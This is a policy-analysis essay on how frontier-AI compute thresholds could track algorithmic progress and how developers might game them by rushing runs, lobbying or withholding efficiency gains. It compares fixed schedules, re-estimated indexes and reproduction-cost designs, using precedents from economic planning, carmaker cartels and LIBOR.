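A short delay can keep a higher threshold in place for another year. If the agency accepts evidence until 31 October for a threshold that takes effect on 1 January, a developer can do this by publishing an efficiency gain on 1 November. Outsiders would find it hard to prove that the developer delayed for this reason, because companies also hold back research until they have launched a product or applied for a patent.

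Once the developer publishes the efficiency gain, the agency has to account for it at the next review by cutting the threshold to a third, from 5×10^25 to 1.7×10^25 FLOP, even if nobody makes further progress. Training runs between those sizes lose their exemption, and if developers hear of the cut in advance, some may rush to finish before it takes effect. The developer that caused the cut may escape it, because it has already trained its model.

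The effect on other developers depends on whether they learn the method or only that someone has one. The table gives the computation that the largest exempt run would have taken with the original methods.

| What others know about the threefold gain | Threshold | Largest exempt run, developer with the gain | Largest exempt run, other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5×10^25 | 3×10^26 | 10^26 |
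| The method, which everyone adopts | 1.7×10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Only the size of the gain | 1.7×10^25 | 10^26 | 3.3×10^25 |

If the developer publishes the method, rivals that adopt it can use a third of the computation to train models as capable as before and remain exempt. The threshold cut then mainly hurts developers that are partway through a run with older methods or cannot switch quickly. The developer that made the discovery loses more, because it can no longer train a model with three times the effective computation the legislature intended.

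### The ratchet effect

Economists have studied a similar problem in planned economies, where a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called the use of current performance to set future targets an almost universal feature of economic planning. A factory therefore had to weigh the reward for doing well now against a harder target later. Economists call the resulting incentive to hold back the ratchet effect.

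Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, modelled the choice over two periods. A planner does not know whether a factory is efficient. It pays enough for an inefficient factory to break even, so an efficient one makes a profit. If the efficient factory produces as much as it profitably can in the first period, the planner learns the truth and sets terms for the second that leave it no profit. The factory can avoid this by producing only as much as an inefficient one would. Roughly, it hides its efficiency if

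A < δ × S

where A is the profit it gives up now by producing less, S is the profit it protects in the second period, and δ is the weight it puts on the future. In an intermediate range, it hides only some of the time.

The planner could do at least as well by committing in advance to how it will revise the terms. Freixas and colleagues assume that it can't commit, because planners can change their minds and their successors may not honour the promise. An AI agency would have the same difficulty. It could promise to ignore newly disclosed gains for two years, but it would face great pressure to break that promise if somebody published a method that made dangerous models ten times cheaper to train.

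Freixas and colleagues expected the same behaviour from regulated companies whose permitted prices fall when they become more efficient. Experiments partly support the theory. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects when workers and firms faced no competition, but competition in the labour market nearly eliminated them. AI developers also compete fiercely, but the comparison is loose because they cannot easily change regulators the way a worker who has revealed a talent can change employers.

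Evidence from real companies is less favourable to the theory. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2024) used nine annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019. Companies raised targets after good performance, but the managers who had performed well still found their next targets easier. The study therefore rejects the ratchet hypothesis for senior managers. The pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible, which fits the idea that people hide less when they trust their superiors not to take back the whole gain. A legislature that changes every few years would struggle to build the trust that a company can develop over years of dealing with the same manager.

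### Would the threshold change what developers publish?

An AI developer loses much less by hiding an efficiency gain than a factory does. The factory has to produce less, while the developer can use its best method in full without disclosing it. Secrecy may even make up for any loss by keeping the method from competitors.

For that reason, a developer's silence is poor evidence that it is gaming a threshold. Let B be what it would gain from publishing, through reputation, recruitment or outside improvements to the method, after subtracting what it would lose to competitors. Let H be what a lower threshold would cost it, and q the chance that its disclosure causes the reduction. The threshold changes its decision only if B is positive and

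q × H > B

If B is negative, the developer would have kept the secret anyway.

Suppose publishing an efficiency gain is worth $2 million to a developer but has an even chance of lowering the threshold. If the lower threshold would subject the developer to reporting duties costing $3 million, the expected loss is $1.5 million, so it publishes. If the threshold is a ban and would block a training run worth $100 million, the expected loss is $50 million, so it stays silent. These figures are invented, but a ban should give most developers near the threshold a stronger reason to withhold than reporting duties would.

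The chance q also depends on how the agency builds the index. Suppose it averages the progress of ten developers, nine of which have improved twofold and one sixfold. The average is 2.4, so the threshold falls to 4.2×10^25 FLOP. The developer with the sixfold gain could disclose everything and still train its model of 4×10^25 FLOP without being covered. It would have more reason to hide the gain if the index tracked the best model, as it would have to for a ban on a capability.

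Unlike a factory's target, a compute threshold applies to every developer. If a developer publishes an efficiency gain and the threshold is lowered as a result, its competitors share the burden. They might therefore want it to stay silent even when it would prefer to publish. An industry-wide agreement to withhold efficiency gains is one way to prevent it from publishing.

### Carmakers that held back together

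Carmakers have faced such accusations twice. According to Time magazine, the US Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association in 1969 for "hindering and delaying" antipollution devices as far back as 1953. The case never went to trial. The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which replaced a judgment of October 1969, contains no finding or admission of fact.

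In the second case, *Case AT.40178* (2021), the European Commission found that between 2009 and 2014 Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated the size of their tanks for AdBlue, a liquid that helps remove nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. It concluded that this could restrict competition to clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum. According to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021), the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million, and its competition chief said the companies had the technology to do better than the law required.

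The case is good evidence that competitors will sometimes agree not to use a better technology. It is weaker evidence of the ratchet effect, because the Commission did not, in its letter, attribute the agreement to a fear of tighter standards. The companies could also have wanted to save money or space in their cars.

Both cases suggest how competition law could limit collective secrecy about AI methods. The American judgment barred the carmakers from agreeing not to make individual statements to regulators, and required them to send the Justice Department any agreement with another manufacturer that restricted publicity about pollution research. A similar rule for AI developers would expose agreements to withhold efficiency research, but would not apply to a company that kept its own research secret without such an agreement. Joint lobbying would probably remain lawful. The European Commission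 declined to investigate the carmakers' common position on future legislation, but warned them not to use such discussions to coordinate their market conduct.

### Disclosing a gain to burden competitors

A company that wants a high g so that the law covers smaller rivals may prefer to disclose its efficiency gains. Erben and colleagues also warn of strategic disclosure to gain an advantage over rivals.

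Publishing the full method is a weak way to do this, because competitors can use it. The company does better by publishing a model's test scores and training computation while keeping the method secret. The agency then has evidence of a sixfold gain and lowers the threshold to 1.7×10^25 FLOP, but competitors' methods are still only twice as efficient as the original ones. The law now covers a competitor's model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, which is equivalent to only 6×10^25 FLOP with the original methods, even though the legislature meant to exempt anything below 10^26.

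An agency could refuse to count a gain until the method is public or an independent team has reproduced the result. That would protect smaller developers from unsupported figures, but a secret gain would then never lower the threshold, even if the agency knew about it. This drawback seems acceptable for reporting duties, but not for a ban that the owner of the secret method could break.

### What developers publish now

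Leading developers publish little about their training computation or methods. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, of the companies with specialised reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated compute. They had to base much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with AI company employees. When developers give a figure for training computation, they often do not explain how they arrived at it.

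Epoch AI's 2026 review still found too few public figures on post-training to estimate a trend. An index built from public data would therefore be weakest on post-training, where a developer could most easily hide a large gain.

Nobody has shown that regulation caused developers' secrecy about training, and some of that secrecy predates compute thresholds. In March 2023, seven months before the first government compute threshold, OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, training computation or training method, citing competition and safety. Publishing an efficiency gain also doesn't automatically lower any existing threshold, so developers have no reason to hide gains to prevent that. Existing thresholds may still discourage disclosure, because a published figure above 10^25 FLOP is evidence that the EU's heavier duties apply.

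DeepSeek's openness about its efficiency gains doesn't settle whether other developers would withhold theirs, either. Its V3 model took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues, which is well below the EU threshold. A developer just under the threshold might be less open.

If a legislature adopted an index, researchers could compare developers close to the threshold with those far above it, and check whether the first group began publishing less before each evidence deadline and more just after. Without such a comparison, critics would probably blame the threshold for secrecy and developers would cite commercial causes, even when the other explanation was correct.

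### The LIBOR precedent

An agency could ask developers for figures directly instead of relying on public information. But developers could manipulate the figures they report, as some banks did when they supplied the figures for a major financial benchmark.

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, helped set the interest on loans and financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each day, a panel of banks estimated the rate at which they could borrow from other banks. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarter of the estimates and averaged the rest. Traders at some banks asked the colleagues who submitted the estimates to shift them to make the traders' positions more profitable. During the financial crisis, Barclays also submitted low figures so that it would not look short of money. In June 2012 British and American authorities fined Barclays about £290 million,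 and later fined several other banks.

Discarding extreme estimates did not prevent the manipulation. A small change in one submission could still move the average, and several banks could skew their figures slightly in the same direction. An AI agency that took the median of developers' reports would be vulnerable to similar manipulation if most developers wanted a high threshold.

Britain responded by regulating the submission of estimates, making it a crime to manipulate LIBOR, and replacing the bankers' association that had run it. Banks also had to base their figures on real transactions where possible, but they no longer lent to each other often enough for this, so many submissions still rested on judgement. Regulators eventually abandoned the benchmark. Most LIBOR rates ended in 2021 and the main dollar rates in 2023. In the United States, a rate calculated from actual overnight loans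 replaced LIBOR.

An agency compiling an AI index should collect developers' records of chip-hours, utilisation and test scores, and calculate progress itself. If it asked developers how much more efficient their methods had become, it would be relying on the kind of self-reported estimates that made LIBOR easy to manipulate. Records are more readily available for AI than they were for LIBOR, because every large training run leaves them. Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to keep careful accounts of its computation because it is so expensive.

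### Confidential reporting

Under a reporting system, each developer would give the agency those records in confidence. Training computation and test scores are enough to show a gain, so the developer would not have to describe its method. Erben and colleagues prefer figures based on chip use partly because the alternative requires details of a model's design and data that companies guard more closely.

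The reporting duty would have to start well below the main threshold. In the example above, the developer's run of 4×10^25 FLOP is exempt, so a rule that applied only to covered models would miss the run that reveals the gain. A reporting floor at a tenth of the threshold, or 5×10^24 FLOP, would catch it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a lower floor of 10^22 FLOP, partly so that its technical body can roughly keep up with algorithmic progress and adjust the limits.

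If a developer reports a secret gain confidentially and the agency lowers the threshold for everyone, other developers face the lower threshold without the method that justifies it, as in the last row of the table. The announcement would also reveal the gain to competitors. If public evidence points to twofold progress and the agency announces sixfold, every competitor knows that somebody has a method three times as efficient as its own.

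The agency could instead leave the general threshold at 5×10^25 FLOP and adjust only the compute count of the developer with the better method. It would multiply that developer's run of 4×10^25 FLOP by three, giving 1.2×10^26 FLOP, which would bring the run above the threshold. This is fairer to competitors, but it recreates the factory's problem in full. Only the developer that made the efficiency gain would face a stricter test because of it, so that developer would have a strong reason to understate the gain.

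### Checking the reports

A developer might understate its progress by reporting more training computation than it used or by submitting a poorly finished version of its model for testing. Cloud providers' records can expose inflated computation figures. To keep developers from submitting a weaker model, the agency would have to test the version that customers or the developer's own staff use.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to enforce limits on AI research, several of which would also help with undisclosed efficiency gains. One is to look for capability gains that a developer's declared methods can't explain. If a model trained with 4×10^25 FLOP performs as well as public methods would predict for 1.2×10^26 FLOP, the agency should ask why. Another is to use AI tools that scan a developer's code and report only possible violations. A third is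 to place full-time auditors inside companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

Auditors would do better to watch large training runs than to search for discoveries. Scher cites research which found that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. No known method can reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a developer usually needs more computation to confirm a gain and a large run to benefit from it.

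Employees could report efficiency gains that auditors miss. Scher suggests copying the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. With New York's maximum penalty of $3 million, an informant would get at most $900,000, perhaps too little for somebody risking a career at a leading developer. EU fines of up to 3% of global turnover could support much larger rewards. Developers would also need a legal duty to report efficiency gains, because if they may lawfully keep a gain secret, an employee who knows of it has no violation to report.

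The agency could also train models itself. At the chip speeds and rental prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million, and a sixfold efficiency gain would reduce that to about $23 million. A rich government could afford an occasional run, though a proper comparison of methods would need several. The larger problem is that the agency can reproduce only methods it knows about, so its runs could catch exaggerations in published claims but would not reveal undisclosed methods.

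Repeating part of a developer's declared run is cheaper and more useful. The draft treaty allows its technical body to rerun declared work to check the declaration's accuracy. Repeating 1% of a run of 4×10^25 FLOP would cost roughly $560,000. The agency would need the developer's code, data and a saved copy of the partly trained model, so it would have to protect some of the company's most valuable secrets.

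### A list of permitted techniques

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would go beyond asking developers to report new methods by limiting monitored runs to techniques on an approved list. Developers would have to provide all their training code and data before a run, and inspectors would check the code against the list. MIRI, the research institute behind the draft, says the list would probably include methods that existed before the treaty and exclude later ones.

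This largely removes the reward for secrecy in monitored runs, because a developer cannot use a method without disclosing it. It could even encourage disclosure before the treaty takes effect, since a developer with an unpublished method would want to reveal it in time for it to count as an existing method. Negotiators would have to decide whether to accept these late disclosures, which would raise the capability of every permitted run, or close the list earlier.

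The treaty's list of methods would be much harder to apply than a limit on computation. Its definition of methods includes the selection and generation of training data, so inspectors would need to recognise a better data mix as well as a new algorithm. Many changes would be small variations on something already permitted. Nobody would check runs below 10^22 FLOP. MIRI acknowledges that the plan is a gamble that secret research won't make such small runs sufficient for superintelligence, and that hidden clusters would remain a danger.

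Such a list makes sense only for a treaty meant to stop progress. Under a reporting law, it would force developers to ask permission for the improvements that the index is supposed to measure. A milder rule could let developers use any method but require them to register it confidentially before a large run. The agency would learn about new methods sooner, and an unregistered method in the code would be a clear violation that an auditor or employee could report.

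## How exposed each of the three designs is to each tactic

Whether a tactic benefits a developer depends on what developers know before a cut and what information determines the size of the cut. The three designs differ in both. The scenario below applies each design to the same developers, with the same rate of progress, for two years.

### The scenario

A law takes effect on 1 January of year one with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the compute used to train the reference model. The efficiency of the best training methods, published or not, improves steadily by a factor of 2.83 a year, so the compute needed to match the reference model halves every eight months. The law counts cumulative compute and uses the end of training as the cut-off event.

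Under the fixed schedule and the index, the threshold falls every 1 January, and the agency measures progress correctly unless somebody influences it. Under the reproduction-cost design, the multiplier a is 1, and the threshold falls on the day somebody publishes a way to match the reference model with less computation. Developers publish two such methods, on 1 October of year one and 1 September of year two, and each uses the least computation possible at the time.

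Three developers work under the law:

- The large developer trains its models with 10^27 FLOP.
- The middle developer plans one run of 6×10^25 FLOP on 14,600 chips, from 1 November of year one to 28 February. This is the run used earlier to work out the cost of hurrying.
- The small developer trains its models with 5×10^24 FLOP.

| Date | Fixed schedule | Re-estimated index | Reproduction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
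| 1 January, year one | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 October, year one | 10^26 | 10^26 | 4.6×10^25 |
| 1 January, year two | 3.5×10^25 | 3.5×10^25 | 4.6×10^25 |
| 1 September, year two | 3.5×10^25 | 3.5×10^25 | 1.8×10^25 |
| 1 January, year three | 1.25×10^25 | 1.25×10^25 | 1.8×10^25 |

The scenario assumes that a legislature settles on eight months, which is plausible, since *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put the halving time at 8, 6 and 7½ months, although one of them studied the cost of running models. The scenario also assumes that the law does not slow progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) supports this, finding that only very tight limits on computation would slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

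Steady progress is the least realistic assumption, because a few changes account for most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured. A developer's training runs also vary in size. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, so even a large developer's models may not all be far above the threshold.

### What each developer knows and does

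Under the **fixed schedule**, all three developers know the date and size of both cuts when the law passes. Only the middle developer has to act in year one. It can double its cluster for two months, start its run in early September, or shrink the run by about 41%. It can also ask the legislature to delay the cut. Its run ends 59 days after the cut, so a two-month delay would help it as much as 14,200 extra chips. Other developers with runs due in January or February would also benefit and could share the cost of lobbying.

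The large developer has the opposite interest, because the cut puts a smaller rival under duties the large developer already has. The small developer is exempt throughout the two years, but a third cut would lower the threshold to 4.4×10^24 FLOP and cover it, so it might join the campaign for a delay. None of them can change the next cut by hiding or publishing a method. But a spectacular published gain could persuade the legislature to speed up the schedule, so a weak motive for secrecy remains.

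**Re-estimated index.** Developers know the review date and the formula but not g, the agency's figure for progress. This uncertainty does less to discourage rushing than one might expect. The middle developer's run stays exempt only if

10^26 ÷ g ≥ 6×10^25, or g ≤ 1.67

and six of the eight published estimates compared earlier are higher than that. It should expect to lose its exemption and has almost as much reason to hurry as under the schedule.

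Uncertainty matters more for smaller runs. A developer planning a run of 1.5×10^25 FLOP could ignore the first scheduled cut, but under the index the run would be covered if g exceeded 6.7, as it does in three of the eight estimates. The index therefore gives more developers a reason to hurry, though some will later find that they didn't need to.

By the same arithmetic, a developer planning a run of 4×10^25 FLOP would have to persuade the agency to lower g from 2.83 to 2.5, and it can cite a published average to support that figure. The middle developer would have to get g down to 1.67, which is much harder to defend.

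Lobbying is easier still if a cut needs political approval. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill under which the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. If an index worked this way, opponents could block a cut just by preventing a vote, whereas they would have to win a vote to stop a scheduled cut.

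The effect of one developer's silence depends on how much data the agency has, and it may have very little. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 tests into a single capability score for each model and related it to training computation:

capability = k × log(training computation) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with computation, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Estimating k required models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. The data were sufficient for only three such families, all from Meta, with four models each.

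Taken separately, the three families imply progress of fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold a year. An agency using only one of them would set the first-year threshold at 2×10^25, 2.5×10^25 or 5×10^24 FLOP. If Meta had withheld the figures for its newest family, only the fivefold and fourfold estimates would have been available. An index can therefore depend on one company's disclosures even when its formula averages over many models.

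Even good-faith improvements to an index can give developers something to lobby over. Epoch AI moved its capability index, which uses the approach developed by Ho and colleagues, to a new statistical model on 4 November 2026. If a threshold cut on the following 1 January had depended on those scores, the agency would have had eight weeks to choose between the old method and the new one, and developers would have pressed for whichever gave the lower g.

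**Reproduction cost.** Only a developer that already has a method that needs less compute knows when the threshold will next fall or by how much. If a rival publishes the October result, the threshold drops to 4.6×10^25 FLOP one month before the middle developer's run begins. That is too late to rush the run, but the developer can still shrink it by 24%.

If the middle developer made the discovery itself, it controls the date of the cut and does not need to rush. By delaying publication from 1 October to 1 March, it can finish its run under the old threshold without any extra chips. It gives up only five months of credit for the discovery, though it risks somebody else publishing first.

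The other two developers are more likely to publish. The large developer would welcome a cut that burdens its rival, and the small developer is far enough below the threshold to publish for its reputation. A result therefore stays hidden only if everyone who has it prefers not to publish it. Suppose three developers find similar methods independently and each has an 80% chance of keeping quiet. The chance that none of them publishes is 0.8^3, or about 51%.

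### How far one result can move a minimum

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the source of Scher's sixtyfold estimate, tracks the least computation used so far to reach each of several benchmark scores. This is the closest existing measurement to a reproduction-cost threshold. An agency applying that design would track the least computation used to match its reference model in much the same way.

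Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of these scores. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with roughly a tenth of the estimated computation. A threshold based on Grok 3 would have fallen by about 90% in that week because Grok 3's figure was a poor guide to what other developers could already do, not because anyone had made methods ten times better.

At another score, three models determine the trend, and removing one of them changes the estimated rate of progress from 70-fold a year to 1.15-fold. Estimates are steadier at scores with more models. At one score with seven models, leaving out any single model gives estimates between about 50-fold and 320-fold a year.

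Mistakes have a similar effect. In early versions of the analysis, wrong compute figures for a couple of models pushed the overall estimate to about 200-fold a year. A measure based on the lowest figure is especially vulnerable, because one figure that is too low sets a new record, whereas one that is too high usually changes nothing.

### The four tactics compared

Splitting a run works the same way under all three designs, and a rule that counts cumulative compute prevents it in each. Distillation causes a further problem wherever the threshold depends on new results. Under the index, other models dilute the effect of one distilled model on g. Under the reproduction-cost design, if a distilled copy like the one in the earlier example, trained with 2×10^24 FLOP, counted as a reproduction, even the small developer would come under the law.

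| Tactic | Fixed schedule | Re-estimated index | Reproduction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing runs | High: developers know the date and size of every cut years ahead | Fairly high: they know the date, and large runs in the band will probably lose their exemption | Low for most: only a developer with an unpublished result can foresee a cut |
| Splitting and relabelling | Depends on the counting rules | Depends on the counting rules; distilled models can also raise g | Depends on the counting rules; one distilled copy can also set the threshold |
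| Lobbying | Moderate: opponents can seek a delay, but usually need a new law | High: every review reopens the choice of models, tests and weights | Moderate: the main choices come at the start, but developers can dispute each new result |
| Withholding or timing disclosure | Very low: no later result enters the formula | Moderate: other data dilute one developer's silence, unless data are scarce | High: a single result determines the threshold |

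The evidence is stronger for the schedule's ratings than for the ratings on withholding. The schedule's weaknesses have clear precedents in other fields. Buyers of trucks and chips bought early to get ahead of rules they expected, and the EU postponed AI duties days before they were due to start. The ratings for withholding rest mainly on reasoning about incentives, and studies of the ratchet effect among company managers give them little support. Erben and colleagues similarly associate strategic timing with regular review dates, and strategic disclosure with all three of the approaches they compared, each of which relies on new information.

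### Resistance to gaming and accuracy

A fixed schedule gains much of its resistance to gaming by ignoring information that might correct it. If true progress is p-fold a year, the ratio of the scheduled threshold to the correct one after t years is

(p ÷ 2.83)^t

where the correct threshold is the computation then needed to match the reference model. Twofold and tenfold progress are both realistic tests. They are the lower end of the 80% interval and the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

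With twofold progress, the schedule's threshold after two years is half the correct level, and the law covers runs that the legislature meant to exempt. With tenfold progress, the threshold is 12.5 times too high. A developer could then use 1.25×10^25 FLOP to train an exempt model that would have taken 1.25×10^27 FLOP when the law began. It could do this without hurrying, splitting its run, lobbying or hiding anything.

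The table compares these errors with the effects of gaming. In one case, lobbying halves the agency's g at every review. In another, nobody publishes the result due in September of year two.

| Threshold after two years | Progress of 2 a year | Progress of 2.83 a year | Progress of 10 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct level | 2.5×10^25 | 1.25×10^25 | 10^24 |
| Fixed schedule | Half the correct level | Correct | 12.5 times too high |
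| Index, correct measurement | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Index, lobbying halves g | 4 times too high | 4 times too high | 4 times too high |
| Reproduction cost, both results published | 1.3 times too high | 1.4 times too high | 2.2 times too high |
| Reproduction cost, later result hidden | 2.4 times too high | 3.7 times too high | 18 times too high |

An index distorted this badly is still more accurate than an untouched schedule unless true progress is between about 1.4- and 5.7-fold a year. Tadepalli's average of 2.5 and the 2024 estimate of 2.7 are within that range, while Epoch AI's best guess of 10 is well above it. If the agency measured total progress since the law began, and lobbying halved that total, the range would narrow to between two- and fourfold. People who agree about how developers would behave may therefore reasonably disagree about which design is better if they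 disagree about how fast methods improve.

Reproduction cost has the widest spread of outcomes. It tracks fast progress reasonably well when developers publish their results, but it can do worse than a schedule nobody has updated if they hide one important result.

An agency could check whether a schedule has gone wrong. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends using capability tests to calibrate a compute threshold over time, and testing models just below the threshold would show whether those models had become too capable. Ho and colleagues tried to detect changes in the pace of progress. In simulations with moderate noise, their method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when every model sped up, but it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

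On real data, the method found that the most capable models began improving 1.95 times as fast in about April 2024, just below the twofold change needed to count as a detection. Some of that improvement could have come from larger training runs rather than better methods. Such a signal is a reason to investigate, but it is too unreliable to trigger an automatic threshold change.

### Smaller steps and other cut-off events

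Monthly cuts would remove most of the schedule's exposure to rushing. The threshold would fall below 6×10^25 FLOP on 1 July of year one, so to rush, the middle developer would have to finish its run four months before it had planned to start. It would do better to shrink the run or comply. Cuts this small would make the schedule the hardest of the three designs to game, although developers could still lobby for a delay.

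Frequent cuts work much less well for an index. Heim and Koessler argue for revising thresholds as often as "every couple of months", according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*. In the scenario, true progress over two months is only 1.19-fold, which is hard to detect when estimates differ severalfold. Developers would also have six reviews a year to lobby over instead of one. An agency could instead re-estimate progress once a year and spread the resulting cut over the next twelve months, which would keep the steps small without more measurements.

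The cut-off event matters most under the reproduction-cost design, because it determines how long a developer has to keep a result secret. Suppose the middle developer has its result on 1 October. It can publish after one month if the threshold depends on when training starts, but has to wait five months if it depends on when training ends, and about seven if it depends on the release date. If there is a 10% chance each month that somebody else publishes a similar result, the chance that the secret lasts long enough is 90% under the start rule, 59% under the end rule and 48% under the release rule.

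A later cut-off event is harder on developers that had no warning. If a rival published on 1 December, the threshold would fall to 3.9×10^25 FLOP when the middle developer was a quarter of the way through its run. Under a ban with the end of training as the cut-off event, that developer would have to stop the run at less than two-thirds of its planned size. A legislature could avoid this by using the start of training as the cut-off event, but that rule also makes withholding easiest. Yearly cuts on known dates create less of a conflict because developers can plan a run around them.

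### Who runs the reproduction

The reproduction-cost design is the most exposed to withholding if the threshold depends on what developers choose to publish. Developers can't keep the threshold high just by staying silent if they have to register new methods confidentially and the agency can test them. The design might then be harder to game than an index, because the agency would have to verify one result instead of defending a set of models, tests and weights.

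The tests would have to be large, because a method's savings can grow with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that saves a factor of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and a factor of 1,000 at 10^25. An agency that tested such a method only in small runs would barely lower the threshold, even if the developer had described it honestly. Tests at several sizes would show whether the saving grew, but the agency would still have to extrapolate to the largest runs or pay for a run of that size, and developers would dispute the extrapolation.

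Outside laboratories could run the tests instead, but a single laboratory might make a mistake or favour one side. A law could use the second-lowest figure on record rather than the lowest, so that one false result could not lower the threshold below the last confirmed level. In the scenario, this rule would keep the threshold at 10^26 FLOP until September of year two and then lower it to 4.6×10^25. By the end of that year, the threshold would be 3.7 times too high, the same error as if the September result had stayed hidden. Requiring independent confirmation of each result would be better if laboratories could provide it quickly.

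### Reporting duties and bans

For a reporting duty, a schedule with small steps is probably the best of the three designs, provided progress stays roughly within the range where the schedule is more accurate than a distorted index. Most developers would save too little by avoiding the duty to justify an expensive tactic. An error in the threshold is also tolerable for a while. Some developers do unnecessary paperwork if it is too low, and if it is too high, the government learns less about some models but can correct the threshold later.

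Accuracy matters more for a ban because some errors can't easily be undone. Barnett classes the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. A threshold that is too low delays useful work, but governments can raise it. The schedule's 12.5-fold error under tenfold progress would therefore be much more serious for a ban than for a reporting duty, even if no developer had caused it.

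A ban could leave room for such errors by starting well below the level believed to be dangerous. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* takes this approach. Because nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, MIRI set its draft treaty's limit far below the computation used to train current frontier models, at a run that would cost about a million dollars. But this margin can run out quickly. If the limit starts at a tenth of the dangerous level and halves every eight months in monthly steps, while the dangerous level actually falls tenfold a year, the margin lasts about 22 months.

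Many proposed bans would also collect information that makes withholding harder. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above a limit, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Three of them also require licensing or monitoring from a hundredth of their limit. Miotti and Wasil's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, has a thousandfold gap because it would regulate runs from 10^21 FLOP and ban them from 10^24.

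If the scenario banned runs above its threshold of 10^26 FLOP and monitored runs from 10^24, the middle and small developers would both have to declare their runs. Inspectors could then look for unexplained gains, making it harder to game the index and the reproduction-cost design through secrecy, but developers could still lawfully rush their runs.

If a treaty restricting research stopped all algorithmic progress, the scheduled threshold would keep falling and would be eight times too low after two years. An index and a reproduction-cost threshold would correctly stay where they were. But both would also stay there if developers continued the research in secret, which only inspections could reveal.

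## How much notice and discretion the rules should allow

Under any design, the legislature has to decide how far in advance developers learn of each cut and how freely the agency may depart from its plans. Notice helps developers that plan in good faith. Erben and colleagues estimate that a typical training run lasts two to six months, and a company that starts an exempt run needs some assurance that the run will still be exempt when it ends. But notice also helps developers that want to avoid the lower threshold by acting before it takes effect.

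The run of 6×10^25 FLOP from the earlier examples takes 120 days on 14,600 chips, or 61 days on 28,800. Suppose the cut-off event is the end of training, and the agency announces a threshold cut that would cover runs of this size. With 60 days' notice, a developer that has not started cannot finish in time even on the larger cluster, but a developer already training on the smaller cluster will also lose its exemption if it is less than halfway through. With 180 days' notice, which the FRONTIER Act would require before a higher threshold took effect, both can finish, and the developer that had not started has two months to spare even on the smaller cluster.

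An agency could avoid this conflict by protecting runs already under way instead of giving notice. The lower threshold would take effect on the day it was announced, but any run that had already begun would keep the old one. The agency would need proof that those runs had begun. Erben and colleagues recommend that EU providers send a first notification when they decide how much compute a run will get, typically three to four weeks before training, and the agency could protect every run it had been notified of. Notifying takes little effort, so developers would also notify the agency of runs they had no firm plan to carry out. To prevent this, the agency could withdraw protection from any run that did not start within a month at the declared size. As with confidential reporting, the duty to notify would have to begin below the threshold.

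### Three ways to review a threshold

Erben and colleagues compare three procedures for updating the EU's threshold, which they mostly expect to rise.

One procedure sets the threshold at a fraction of the largest known training run, such as a tenth. If that run used 5×10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5×10^25. This keeps up with the leading developers automatically, but other companies cannot plan for it because they do not know what the leaders will train next. The leaders could also move the threshold by choosing what to disclose. A company that announced a run of 10^27 FLOP would double the threshold. Erben and colleagues' most serious objection is that this procedure may miss improvements in algorithms, since the threshold follows the size of runs and not what developers can do with them.

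Under regular reviews, the agency reconsiders the threshold once or twice a year after consulting industry and technical experts. This gives it time to weigh the evidence on risk and its own capacity to assess models. However, developers can time their training runs and disclosures around the known dates, and if a breakthrough comes just after a review, the agency may have to wait until the next one to respond.

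The third procedure is continuous assessment by an expert body, which can act whenever the evidence changes. Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer this, arguing that permanent staff would notice trends that a review on a single date could miss, and would build up expertise that a committee that meets occasionally would not. A permanent body could also coordinate with foreign regulators to keep developers from moving to the most lenient country. One drawback is that an assessment may take providers by surprise. Another is that developers could disclose a capability they never intend to deploy in order to move the threshold at a convenient moment.

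The same study's summary recommends reviews twice a year, with the option of calling one early. The two recommendations are compatible if the body monitors the field continuously but normally changes the threshold only on known dates. Developers could then still time their runs around scheduled changes, but not around early ones.

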